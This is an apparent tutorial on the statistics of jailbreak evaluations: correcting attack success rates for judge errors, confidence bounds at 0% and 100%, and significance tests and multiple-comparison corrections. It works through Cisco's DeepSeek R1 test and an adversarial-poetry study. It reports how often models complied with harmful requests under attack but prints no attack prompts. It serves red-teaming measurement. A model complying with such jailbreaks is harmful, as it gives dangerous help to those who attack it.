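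Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 17.4%, like Qwen2.5-7B in Gao's test, and, for simplicity, no false positives. If the model being tested complies with 10% of harmful requests, the judge records a success on only 1.74% of all harmful requests. A test of 50 requests then gives a success rate of 0% about 42% of the time (0.9826^50), compared with 0.5% of the time with a perfect judge.

The one-sided upper bound of 5.8% after 0 successes in 50 therefore applies only to the measured rate. Dividing it by the judge's sensitivity gives an upper bound of about 33% for the true rate. Including Qwen2.5-7B's false positive rate of 0.9% lowers that bound only to about 30%. Assuming no false positives, lowering the bound on the true rate to 5.8% with this judge would take 295 requests with no measured successes.

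A reported 100% is vulnerable to the opposite error. If the judge marked every response as a success, it missed none, and only false positives can make the figure too high. The lowest true rate consistent with the result comes from assuming perfect sensitivity:

lower bound on true rate = (lower bound on measured rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate).

For Cisco's 50 successes in 50, the lower bound on the measured rate is 94.2%. A false positive rate of 16% would reduce it to 93.1%, and a rate of 50% to 88.4%. Even a poor judge changes the bound little, because for the true rate to be much lower, the judge would have to be wrong about many responses in the same test. This doesn't hold for a judge that flags nearly everything as a success, such as a search for refusal phrases applied to a model that answers with nonsense.

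Cisco had people check the responses that its software had recorded as jailbreaks. This is the right check for DeepSeek R1's rate of 100%, because harmful responses wrongly recorded as refusals could not have affected it. The check would not find such errors in o1-preview's results, where they could have made the rate of 26% too low.

### Adding the judge's uncertainty to the interval

These bounds treat the judge's error rates as known. In practice, testers estimate these rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of responses labelled by humans and by the judge, and the estimates are uncertain too.

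One simple way to account for uncertainty in the judge's sensitivity is to split the 5% risk of error between the test and the calibration set. Suppose the judge caught all 30 harmful responses in a calibration set. This is also a boundary result, so the judge's true sensitivity could be below 100%, but it is at least 0.025^(1/30), or 88.4%, with 97.5% confidence. After no successes in 50 requests, the measured rate is at most 7.1% with the same confidence. Both bounds hold together at least 95% of the time, so the upper bound on the true rate is 7.1%/0.884, or 8.0%. If the calibration set had only ten harmful responses and the judge caught them all, the upper bound would be 10.3%.

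For the general case, Lee and colleagues approximate the variance of the corrected rate. Let t be the true rate, m the measured rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate. With n test responses and a calibration set of n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful responses, the variance is about

[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + t² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)².

The numerator's three terms come from the test, the estimated false positive rate and the estimated sensitivity. The denominator makes the interval very wide when the judge barely distinguishes harmful responses from harmless ones. When the measured rate is 0% or 100%, the first term would be zero, so Lee and colleagues add imaginary successes and failures to the counts, much as Agresti and Coull do.

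In Gao's counts, Qwen2.5-7B caught 47 of 270 harmful responses and flagged 3 of 326 harmless ones as harmful. With a judge this inaccurate, the correction method gives a 95% interval of 0% to 45% after no successes in 50 requests. With a perfect judge, the interval would be 0% to 7.1%. In simulations with 1,000 test responses and a calibration set of 200, the corrected intervals had close to 95% coverage at every true rate from 0% to 100%, while uncorrected intervals almost always missed the true rate.

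The formula still relies on a normal approximation, which is less reliable with 50 responses and a true rate near zero. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect blood test to estimate how many people have antibodies to a disease. One solution, in *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (2021), is to build the interval as before, from the true rates that the data do not reject, but to allow for the whole range of plausible error rates when testing each true rate. In simulations for *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020), most methods had adequate coverage when 10% of people had the disease, but only the exact method and one variant of the bootstrap did at 0.4%.

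A tester who only needs to show that the rate is below some limit can adjust the limit instead. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) replaces it with

false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × limit.

For Qwen2.5-7B, a 5% limit on the true rate corresponds to a limit of about 1.7% on the measured rate. Passing the test then takes about 170 requests without a recorded success, compared with 59 with a perfect judge. This calculation again treats the judge's error rates as known.

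People could also read and label the responses themselves. Lee and colleagues compared using a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge with using them to measure the rate directly. If the judge correctly labels 95% of harmful responses and 95% of harmless ones, measuring directly is more precise when the true rate is below about 6% or above about 94%, even if the judge can label unlimited extra responses. People can read every response in a test of 20 or 50 requests with one response each.

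### Why multiplying by precision is not enough

Some researchers use a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of responses flagged as successes that are truly harmful. Gao recommends this for judges that flag too many responses. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5%, so the correction lowers its measured rate from 53% to 44%, close to the 45% from human labels.

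The exact relationship is

true rate = measured rate × precision / sensitivity.

Multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision removes false positives but does not restore the successes the judge missed. The HarmBench classifier missed few, so this made little difference. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the corrected rate is 8%, but the true rate is 45%. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not help judges that miss many successes.

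Precision also depends on how many responses are harmful. If a model never complies, every success the judge reports is false, so even a good judge has zero precision. Precision measured on one set of responses can therefore be badly wrong for another. The table applies the 83.5% precision to models with different true attack success rates, holding the classifier's sensitivity and false positive rate constant.

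| True rate | Measured rate, on average | Measured rate × 0.835 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0% | 13.3% |
| 2% | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| 45% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| 95% | 93.3% | 77.9% |
| 100% | 97.4% | 81.3% |

The full correction would recover the first column in every row. The precision correction works only when the true rate is near 45%, the share of harmful responses in the set used to measure precision. It also leaves a score of exactly 0% unchanged, whatever the precision. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the full correction likewise stayed accurate when the calibration and test sets had different true rates, while methods that assumed equal rates became biased.

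Some studies can estimate only a judge's precision. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Leo Schwinn and colleagues ran common attacks on four open-weight models with 100 HarmBench behaviours. A first judge scored every response, and people labelled only those it had flagged as harmful. This saved labour, since most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal. But nobody checked the responses that the first judge had passed, so the data cannot show how many harmful ones it missed.

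The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442. The larger figure is the sum of 2,370 labels from the researchers and 4,272 from hired labellers. The paper also describes 1,437 responses as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also reports fewer responses at each higher level of harm. People therefore confirmed only about one in five of the responses that the first judge had counted as successes.

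A judge can be wrong in about four of every five flags and still wrongly flag few harmless responses. Suppose it flags 500 of 10,000 responses, 110 of them correctly, and misses no harmful ones. Its precision is 22%, but it has wrongly flagged only 390 of 9,890 harmless responses, a false positive rate of about 4%.

The paper's main finding, that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip, comes from a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful and half harmless. The four judges compared had an average accuracy of 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. An accuracy of 55% on balanced data means that a judge's sensitivity exceeds its false positive rate by only 10 percentage points, too little for a stable correction. But one judge had already labeled all of these responses harmful, which removed the easy refusals. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% to 58%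 of the responses that two of the models gave to plain requests, compared with 90% in Gao's test, which had no such filter. Its accuracy on ordinary test results probably lies between these figures.

The finding still matters for attacks that make thousands of attempts and stop at the first flagged response, because the result then depends on the hard cases. On one small model, an attack with many random variations had the highest measured success rate but the lowest after the precision correction. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour before counting that behaviour as a success.

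An audit should cover responses the judge marked as failures as well as those it marked as successes. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, sampled both in equal numbers. People agreed with the judges on 94% of one sample and 98% of another, and every error was a false success. The paper warns that finding no missed successes in the sample does not prove there are none. This matters most when successes are rare. Suppose a judge marks 50 of 1,000 responses as successes, all correctly, and people check 50 of the other 950 and find no errors. At one-sided 95% confidence, there could still be as many as 53 missed successes, and the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 49%.

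### When the judge errs more on one model than another

A judge can make two equally safe models appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each comply half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. The measured rates differ despite equal accuracy because they also depend on the balance between false positives and false negatives.

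Near 0%, a small difference in the judge's false positive rate can make two models with the same true attack success rate score differently. Suppose neither model ever complies, and the judge correctly labels all of one model's short refusals but wrongly flags 6% of the other's longer ones as successes. On 50 prompts, the first model always scores 0, while the second averages three false successes and scores 0 only 4.5% of the time.

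Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two kinds of judge often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and each attack, which few studies do.

A separate calibration set for each model is expensive, but researchers disagree about when one set can serve several models. Lee and colleagues show that the full correction remains valid on new data if the judge's errors depend only on whether a response is truly a success. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the errors also depend on the model. The data were answers to biology questions, so the rates are for correct answers rather than successful attacks, but the algebra is the same.

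Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates made the estimate worse. It put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points behind, which excluded the true difference. The judge's sensitivity exceeded its false positive rate by only 9 points on Gemma's answers, compared with 38 on Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

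Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model with intervals, stating whether the models share a calibration set, and weakening the conclusion when the error rates differ. The last step may be the only one possible when the attack success rate is 0% or 100%. A model that truly never complies produces no harmful responses from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity, and one that always complies produces no harmless responses from which to estimate the false positive rate. The tester must then estimate the missing rate from other models, which assumes that the judge's error rates are the same across models. That assumption failed in Fiedler's test.

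### The judges in the poetry study

Bisconti and colleagues judged responses by majority vote of gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The study also tested all three models, so each judged its own responses. DeepSeek R1 also wrote the 1,200 verse versions, so it was writer, test subject and judge in that part of the study.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite research that found language models favour their own output, but it is unclear whether this makes a model more or less likely to call its own response unsafe. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three models judge their own and each other's responses, and concluded that 15 conversations were too few to measure the direction or size of any bias.

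In the poetry study, a judge's vote on its own response matters only when the other two judges disagree. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a rate of 100% on the hand-written poems, and GPT-5 nano, with 0%, were not judges. However, GPT-5 nano has the same developer as the judge gpt-oss-120b, and similar training could make that judge more lenient or more accurate on GPT-5 nano's answers. DeepSeek R1's role as a writer affects only the 1,200 converted prompts. Its own rate on those prompts, 68%, is slightly below the 72% and 77% of the other two DeepSeek models, so there is no obvious sign that its authorship distorted its score.

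Taking the majority vote of three judges reduces errors if the judges make different mistakes. If each had a false positive rate of 5% and erred independently, the majority would mislabel only 0.7% of harmless responses as harmful. But Schwinn and colleagues found behaviours on which their judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong, so a majority vote does not guarantee this improvement.

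The human validation was substantial. Five annotators provided 2,100 labels for 600 responses, spread across models, kinds of harm and kinds of prompt, and the researchers resolved disagreements by hand. Several people labelled many of the responses, so the study could also check whether people agreed with each other. (The introduction instead describes a 5% sample of all outputs, which would be about 3,000 of the 60,000.)

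The paper reports "strong agreement" between the annotators and the panel, but no agreement figure, sensitivity or false positive rate. The 600 labels could have provided all three. If about a quarter of the sample was unsafe, as in the overall results, it would contain about 150 unsafe responses and 450 safe ones. That is enough to estimate a false positive rate near 3% to within about 1.6 percentage points, and a sensitivity near 90% to within about 5. Estimates for single models would be much rougher, since 600 responses spread evenly over 25 models leave only 24 each.

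Bisconti and colleagues expect their rates to be a lower bound on the true vulnerability because they applied a conservative standard. In support, they cite their panel's finding that 8% of responses to the prose prompts were unsafe, compared with the 20% MLCommons reported using its own evaluator, but they caution that the two may use different criteria. They also acknowledge that language models used as judges tend to label too many responses unsafe, which would raise the rates. A measured rate is a lower bound only if missed harmful responses outnumber false positives, and the published figures do not show whether they do.

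Even a fairly poor panel of judges would only slightly lower the bound for Gemini 2.5 Pro's 100%. For a random sample of 20 requests, the one-sided lower bound is 86.1% with perfect judges and about 83% with a false positive rate of 16%. GPT-5 nano's 0% is more sensitive to judge errors. Its upper bound is 13.9% if the panel catches every harmful response, 21% if it catches 65% of them, as Phi-3.5-mini did in Gao's test, and 80% if it catches only 17.4%.

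## Comparing two models when one scores 0% or 100%

Cisco reported that every attack on DeepSeek R1 succeeded and claimed that R1 was less resistant than its rivals. The chart in a later product brief, Cisco (2025), confirms the rates from press reports and adds 86% for GPT-4o and 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Out of 50 requests per model, the algorithm succeeded on 50 for R1, 48 for Llama 3.1 405B, 43 for GPT-4o, 32 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 for o1-preview.

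### Why two separate intervals are not enough

Two models' attack success rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, so the common shortcut of checking for overlap can miss a difference. R1's exact 95% interval runs from 92.9% to 100%, and GPT-4o's from 73.3% to 94.2%. These overlap slightly, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.01.

Requiring the two 95% confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict because it adds their margins of error, as if both estimates were likely to be far off in opposite directions at once. For independent samples, the standard error of a difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is less than SE₁ + SE₂. If the two standard errors are equal, the intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 3.92 standard errors, but the difference is already significant at the 5% level at about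 2.77.

Checking whether one model's rate lies inside the other's interval has the opposite fault. It overstates the evidence for a difference because it ignores the uncertainty in the first model's rate. After 0 successes in 20, the exact interval ends at 16.8%, so a model with 4 successes in 20 (20%) looks clearly worse, although a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.11.

### Fisher's test for separate sets of requests

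Fisher's exact test suits two models that each received their own random draw of requests. It starts from the supposition that the models are equally easy to jailbreak. R1 and GPT-4o together produced 93 successes and 7 failures. If the choice of model made no difference, those 7 failures would be scattered at random over the 100 results, and the chance that all of them land among GPT-4o's 50 is

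50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × … × 44/94 = 0.0062.

The opposite result, with all 7 failures on R1's side, would be just as extreme. Counting both gives a two-sided p-value of 0.012.

### McNemar's test for the same requests

Safety testers usually give every model the same requests, so the results come in pairs. McNemar's test uses only the *discordant pairs*, where the attack worked on one model and failed on the other. It leaves out requests with the same result on both models because these do not favour either one. If the models are equally vulnerable, the attack in each discordant pair is equally likely to have worked on either model.

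This test normally requires the result for every request, which testers rarely publish. But when one model scores 0% or 100%, each model's total is enough. R1 never resisted, so the bottom row of its paired table with GPT-4o, which counts the requests R1 resisted, contains only zeros, and GPT-4o's total determines the other row.

| | GPT-4o jailbroken | GPT-4o resisted |
|---|---|---|
| R1 jailbroken | 43 | 7 |
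| R1 resisted | 0 | 0 |

All 7 discordant pairs go against R1. Under the null hypothesis, each pair is equally likely to go either way, so the probability that all 7 go against R1 is (1/2)^7. Doubling this to count both directions gives a p-value of 0.016. In general, if one model scores 0% or 100% and the other model's result differs on k requests, the exact two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^k.

When neither model scores 0% or 100%, their totals alone do not determine the paired table. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 32 successes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 18 could overlap on anywhere from 0 to 18 requests. The McNemar p-value is 0.0001 with complete overlap and 0.065 with none. In *evalci*, which describes software for comparing language models, Chandrahas (2026) compares nine models for which only totals are public. He therefore uses a test for separate samples and argues that it is conservative, because the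 same questions tend to be hard for different models and a paired test would exploit that.

Pairing two models' outcomes by request gains no precision when one model scores 0% or 100%. R1's outcome was the same on every request, so it cannot correlate with another model's. In the comparison with GPT-4o, Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives a slightly lower p-value than McNemar's, which uses it.

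Cisco's post describes one draw of 50 prompts, which suggests that all six models were tested on the same ones, but it doesn't state this explicitly. The uncertainty doesn't affect the comparisons with R1, because the two tests lead to the same conclusion in every case.

### How large the differences are

A p-value does not tell a reader how far apart two models are. Robert Newcombe's interval for a difference builds on the Wilson interval for each rate. Let p₁ and p₂ be the observed rates, and let l and u mark the lower and upper Wilson limits of each. The interval runs

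from (p₁ − p₂) − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)
to (p₁ − p₂) + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²).

R1's observed attack success rate is 4 percentage points higher than Llama's. The Wilson limits are 92.9% and 100% for R1, and 86.5% and 98.9% for Llama. The interval for the difference therefore runs from 4 − √(7.1² + 2.9²), or −3.7 points, to 4 + √(0² + 9.5²), or 13.5 points.

The formula assumes separate samples. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, adapts it to paired data by adding a term for the correlation between the two sets of results. When one set is all successes or all failures, the correlation is undefined. Newcombe sets it to zero, which makes the paired interval the same as the unpaired one, so the published totals are sufficient here too.

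| R1 (50 of 50) against | Fisher p | Exact McNemar p | Difference in ASR, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (48) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 4 points (−3.7 to 13.5) |
| GPT-4o (43) | 0.012 | 0.016 | 14 points (4.0 to 26.2) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (32) | 0.000001 | 0.000008 | 36 points (22.2 to 49.9) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (18) | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 64 points (48.4 to 75.9) |
| o1-preview (13) | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | 74 points (58.7 to 84.1) |

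These intervals are reasonably reliable at Cisco's sample size. In *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) found that none of the methods they tested has particularly good coverage in small samples when both rates are close to 0% or to 100%. Newcombe's interval needs about 40 observations per group in that case. With 20 poems per model it is only a rough guide, but unlike the textbook formula it does not give an interval of zero width. It puts the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro (20 of 20) and GPT-5 nano (0 of 20) at 77 to 100 percentage points.

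### Which of Cisco's comparisons stand

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly with other leading models, which demonstrated at least partial resistance." The contrast is clear for o1-preview, Claude and Gemini, where even the low end of the interval for the difference from R1 is above 20 points. Llama resisted only two requests, too few to support the claim. If it and R1 were equally vulnerable, a split at least as uneven as 50 successful attacks to 48 would occur about half the time.

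GPT-4o's attack success rate is probably lower than R1's, before any correction for making five comparisons at once, but the difference could be as small as 4 percentage points. A reader commented under the post that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better" than R1, which is fair for Llama but debatable for GPT-4o.

The post also contrasts R1 with "other frontier models, such as o1, which blocks a majority of adversarial attacks". The claim is sound for o1, which resisted on 37 of 50 requests, with an interval for that share entirely above one half. It is misleading as a description of the other models, because only Claude among them resisted on more than half. The results support Cisco's broader statement that R1 lacks robust guardrails "compared to other frontier models" for four of the five models, on HarmBench requests and with this algorithm, provided the judging was equally accurate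 for each model.

In the jailbreak test in DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 85.9% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 30.4% of GPT-4o's and 12.1% of o1's. These percentages can't be compared directly with Cisco's because the requests and attacks were different, but the three models rank in the same order, and the gap between R1 and GPT-4o is much wider.

The report also gives 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model as R1. Cisco suggests that R1's training weakened its safety, and comparing R1 with V3 is better evidence for this than anything in Cisco's test. The comparison still isn't a controlled experiment, since the two models' later training differed in more than the methods Cisco names.

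### The smallest gap a test can detect

If one model scores 0 of 20, a second model needs at least 5 successes in 20 to differ significantly at the 5% level under Fisher's test (p = 0.047). It needs 6 under the exact McNemar test (p = 0.031), because 5 give p = 0.0625. By symmetry, if one model scores 20 of 20, the second needs the same numbers of failures. DeepSeek R1's 17 of 20 in the poetry study is therefore not significantly different from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 20 of 20, despite a gap of 15 percentage points.

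The tests disagree because they randomly reassign results to the models in different ways. Fisher's test shuffles all 40 results freely between the models. The first success has a one-half chance of going to the second model, but each later one has a slightly lower chance (19/39 for the next) because earlier successes have taken some of that model's 20 places. The probability that all five go to the second model is 0.024. McNemar's test only swaps the two models' results on the same request, so each success independently has a one-half chance of going to the second model, and the probability for all five is 0.031. Doubling these values for a two-sided test puts Fisher's below 0.05 and McNemar's above it.

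The study design should determine which test to use. Fisher's test suits models tested on separately drawn requests, and McNemar's suits models tested on the same requests, as with the 20 poems. When one model scores 0% or 100%, a tester who runs both tests and reports the smaller p-value will always report Fisher's.

With more requests, using up one place matters less and the tests converge. From 25 requests per model upward, both require six.

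| Requests per model | Successes needed against 0: Fisher | Exact McNemar | Smallest significant gap (McNemar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 6 | 30 points |
| 50 | 6 | 6 | 12 points |
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 6 points |
| 300 | 6 | 6 | 2 points |

The exact McNemar test is stricter than it needs to be. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test wrongly find a difference at the 5% level. Over 9,595 combinations of sample size and true rates, the exact version did so only 2.0% of the time on average, and 0.9% with 10 to 30 pairs. They advise against the exact version and recommend the mid-P version, whose error rate never exceeded 5%. When one model scores 0% or 100%, the mid-P value is (1/2)^k, half the exact one, where k is the number of prompts on which the models differ. Five successes against 0 of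 20 are then enough for significance at the 5% level (p = 0.031). A tester can reasonably use the mid-P version if they choose it before seeing the results.

A test will often miss a true gap that is only just large enough to be significant when observed. If the first model never complies and the second has a true rate of 30%, the second reaches six successes in 20 requests only 58% of the time. Its true rate would have to be about 37% for an 80% chance of reaching six. With 50 requests, a true rate of 15% gives a 78% chance of reaching six.

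Even much larger tests can fail to distinguish two low rates. In 2026 Cisco sent roughly 30,000 single-turn prompts to 15 models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports attack success rates of 2.19% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% for GPT-5.4. If each model received about 2,000 prompts, treating the results as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.26 for the difference. Cisco would need about 12,500 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

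### When "not significant" is read as "equally safe"

One objection to significance testing is that many readers will conclude from a nonsignificant difference between R1 and Llama that the two are equally weak. The data don't show this, because the interval for the difference reaches 13.5 points. Even when two models both score 0 of 20, which gives a p-value of 1, the highest possible, Newcombe's interval for their difference runs from −16.1 to 16.1 points.

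To support a claim of equality, a tester has to choose an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and show that the true difference is smaller. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. This amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. The correspondence is only approximate for some methods, and PSI AIMS's *Confidence intervals for Proportions*, a guide by pharmaceutical statisticians, cautions that not every interval agrees with its test. For R1 and Llama, the 90% interval is −1.8 to 11.4 points. Because it includes zero and extends past 10 points, Cisco's test shows neither a difference nor equivalence with a 10-point margin.

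A developer replacing an old model may only need to show that the new one isn't worse by more than the margin. This is a *non-inferiority* test, and it uses only one end of the interval.

The equivalence margin must be based on how the model will be used, not on the data, and it is hard to choose well near 0%. With a margin of 5 points, true rates of 0.1% and 5% would count as equivalent, although the second model complies 50 times as often. Narrower margins require many more requests. Even if both models score 0%, it takes 73 requests per model to bring Newcombe's 95% interval for the difference within 5 points of zero, and 381 to bring it within 1 point.

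Bayesian analysis answers the reader's question more directly, with a probability that one model's true rate is higher. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for small comparisons. In their simulations the textbook interval for a difference had far too little coverage in small samples, and intervals based on Fisher's test were too wide. Their simpler method gives each model its own uniform prior, draws many pairs of rates from the two posteriors, and counts how often the first exceeds the second. When one model scores 100%, no simulation is necessary. The probability that R1's true rate is higher than Llama's is

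1 − (49 × 50 × 51)/(100 × 101 × 102) = 88%.

This figure differs from the p-value of about 0.5 because the two measure different things and rest on different assumptions. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham that connects them. Fisher's one-sided p-value, here 0.247, equals the posterior probability that Llama's rate is higher than R1's under priors weighted heavily against the observed difference. These priors in effect add an imaginary failure to R1's results and an imaginary success to Llama's.

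The 88% probability that R1 is worse than Llama doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to matter. The same calculation can give the probability that the difference exceeds a chosen amount. The probability that R1's rate is more than 5 points above Llama's is about 34%, and the probability that it is more than 10 points above is 6%. The probability that R1's rate is more than 5 points above GPT-4o's is about 96%.

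If two models each score 0 of 20, uniform priors give a 67% probability that their true rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. As with a single score of zero, that figure depends heavily on the prior.

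## Ranking dozens of models from the same small test

Comparing every pair of the 25 models in the poetry study takes 25 × 24/2 = 300 tests. If all 25 models were equally vulnerable, tests with a 5% false-positive rate would still show a difference in about 15 pairs.

The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false finding among all the comparisons. For independent tests at the 5% level, it is 26% with six tests and 64% with 20. Many pairs of models share a model, so their comparisons aren't independent and the real rate is somewhat lower. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. In 19% of 2,000 runs, uncorrected tests of the six pairs found at least one difference that did not exist.

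### Three corrections

Cisco's five comparisons with DeepSeek R1 are few enough to show how the usual corrections work. Each correction involves comparing each p-value, here from the exact McNemar test, with a cut-off to determine whether the difference is significant.

| R1 compared with | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | below 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
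| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | below 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.000008 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The *Bonferroni correction* divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here five, and uses the result, 0.01, as the significance threshold for each test. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5% however the tests depend on each other. Three of the five differences meet this threshold.

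*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee with less strict cut-offs:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. That difference and all later ones are not significant.

Holm's cut-offs can rise from one test to the next because finding a real difference is not an error, so only the remaining tests can produce a false positive. The GPT-4o comparison is significant under Holm but not under Bonferroni. The only reason to prefer Bonferroni is that it is easier to do by hand.

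The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* compares the k-th smallest p-value with a cut-off of k × 0.05/5. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below the cut-off, then declares that difference and all those with smaller p-values significant, even if one of them missed its own cut-off. This limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among the differences declared significant. The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular way.

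Bonferroni and Holm suit a reader who wants every declared difference to be real, such as a buyer who may act on any one of them, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a reader who is screening for differences to examine further and can tolerate a few false ones.

The result also depends on which comparisons are included. Cisco's claim involved five, R1 against each of its rivals. Comparing all six models with each other takes 15 comparisons, and the difference between R1 and GPT-4o is then not significant under Holm either (p = 0.012 by Fisher's test, against a cut-off of 0.01). Testers should choose the set of comparisons before they see the results.

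### The 300 pairs in the poetry study

Bisconti and colleagues published each model's total but not its result on each poem, so McNemar's test can be calculated only for pairs in which one model scored 0% or 100%. The table therefore uses Fisher's test for all 300 pairs. Like the earlier intervals, this test treats the poems as a random sample.

| Method | Pairs declared different | Largest p-value accepted |
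|---|---|---|
| No correction | 140 | 0.048 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 115 | 0.019 |
| Holm | 66 | 0.00015 |
| Bonferroni | 66 | 0.00015 |

Using Holm's method adds no significant differences to the 66 already found. After those 66 have passed, its cut-off has risen only from 0.000167 to 0.05/234, or 0.000214, which is still below the next smallest p-value of 0.000244. Six pairs have that p-value, and in each of them one model responded unsafely to 14 poems and the other to 2.

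Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 20 unsafe responses in 20. After either correction, it differs significantly from the 8 of the other 24 models that gave 9 or fewer. The exact McNemar test requires a gap of at least 14 poems, so only GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 differ significantly from it. With the less strict mid-P version, six models do.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b responded unsafely to 10 of the 20 poems, which puts it 50 percentage points from both Gemini 2.5 Pro at 100% and GPT-5 nano at 0%. Each difference has a p-value of 0.00044, which would be strong evidence in a single planned comparison. Both differences are significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, but not under a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

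With 20 requests per model, a model needs at least 5 successes to differ significantly from one with none, using Fisher's test on a single pair. After a Bonferroni correction for 300 pairs, it needs at least 11. With 50 requests per model, the corrected threshold is 13 successes, so the smallest detectable difference from 0% falls from 55 percentage points to 26.

### How other studies compare many models

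Larger benchmarks separate more pairs of models, but can still fail to separate neighbours in the ranking. Chandrahas took published scores for nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, and applied Holm's procedure to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. The ordinary formula for two proportions gives each of these three gaps a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.03, so all three would have been significant without Holm's correction.

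The three gaps have the same Holm-adjusted p-value, 0.065, because Holm's procedure raises each adjusted value to at least the one before it. The procedure takes the original p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests remaining. The multiplier shrinks at each step, so without this rule a larger original p-value could get a smaller adjusted one.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) compared all 36 pairs of nine models on 160 accounting tasks, using Benjamini–Hochberg to correct for multiple comparisons. Only two pairs of neighbours in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable. The tasks gave partial credit and each model's score was an average over three runs, so each task provided more information than a single yes-or-no result.

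An analyst can use a mixed-effects model to analyse all the tested models together. Mandujano Reyes describes each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question and random noise. The question effect accounts for some questions being hard for every model. The analyst first tests whether the models differ at all and, if they do, compares pairs of models with a correction for multiple comparisons.

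The paper applied this to six small open models with similar scores on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without correction, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly, and 3 remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction. The mixed-effects model confirmed two of these three. The third narrowly missed the cut-off of 0.0033 with a p-value of 0.0034, so its significance depends on which of two reasonable methods the analyst picks.

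For yes-or-no scores, the paper recommends checking the result with a rank-based test or a logistic mixed model. But the logistic model has difficulty with rates of 0% and 100% because it uses the logarithm of the odds of success. If each tested model has its own unrestricted effect, the best-fitting value for 20 successes in 20 is infinite.

### Rank confidence sets

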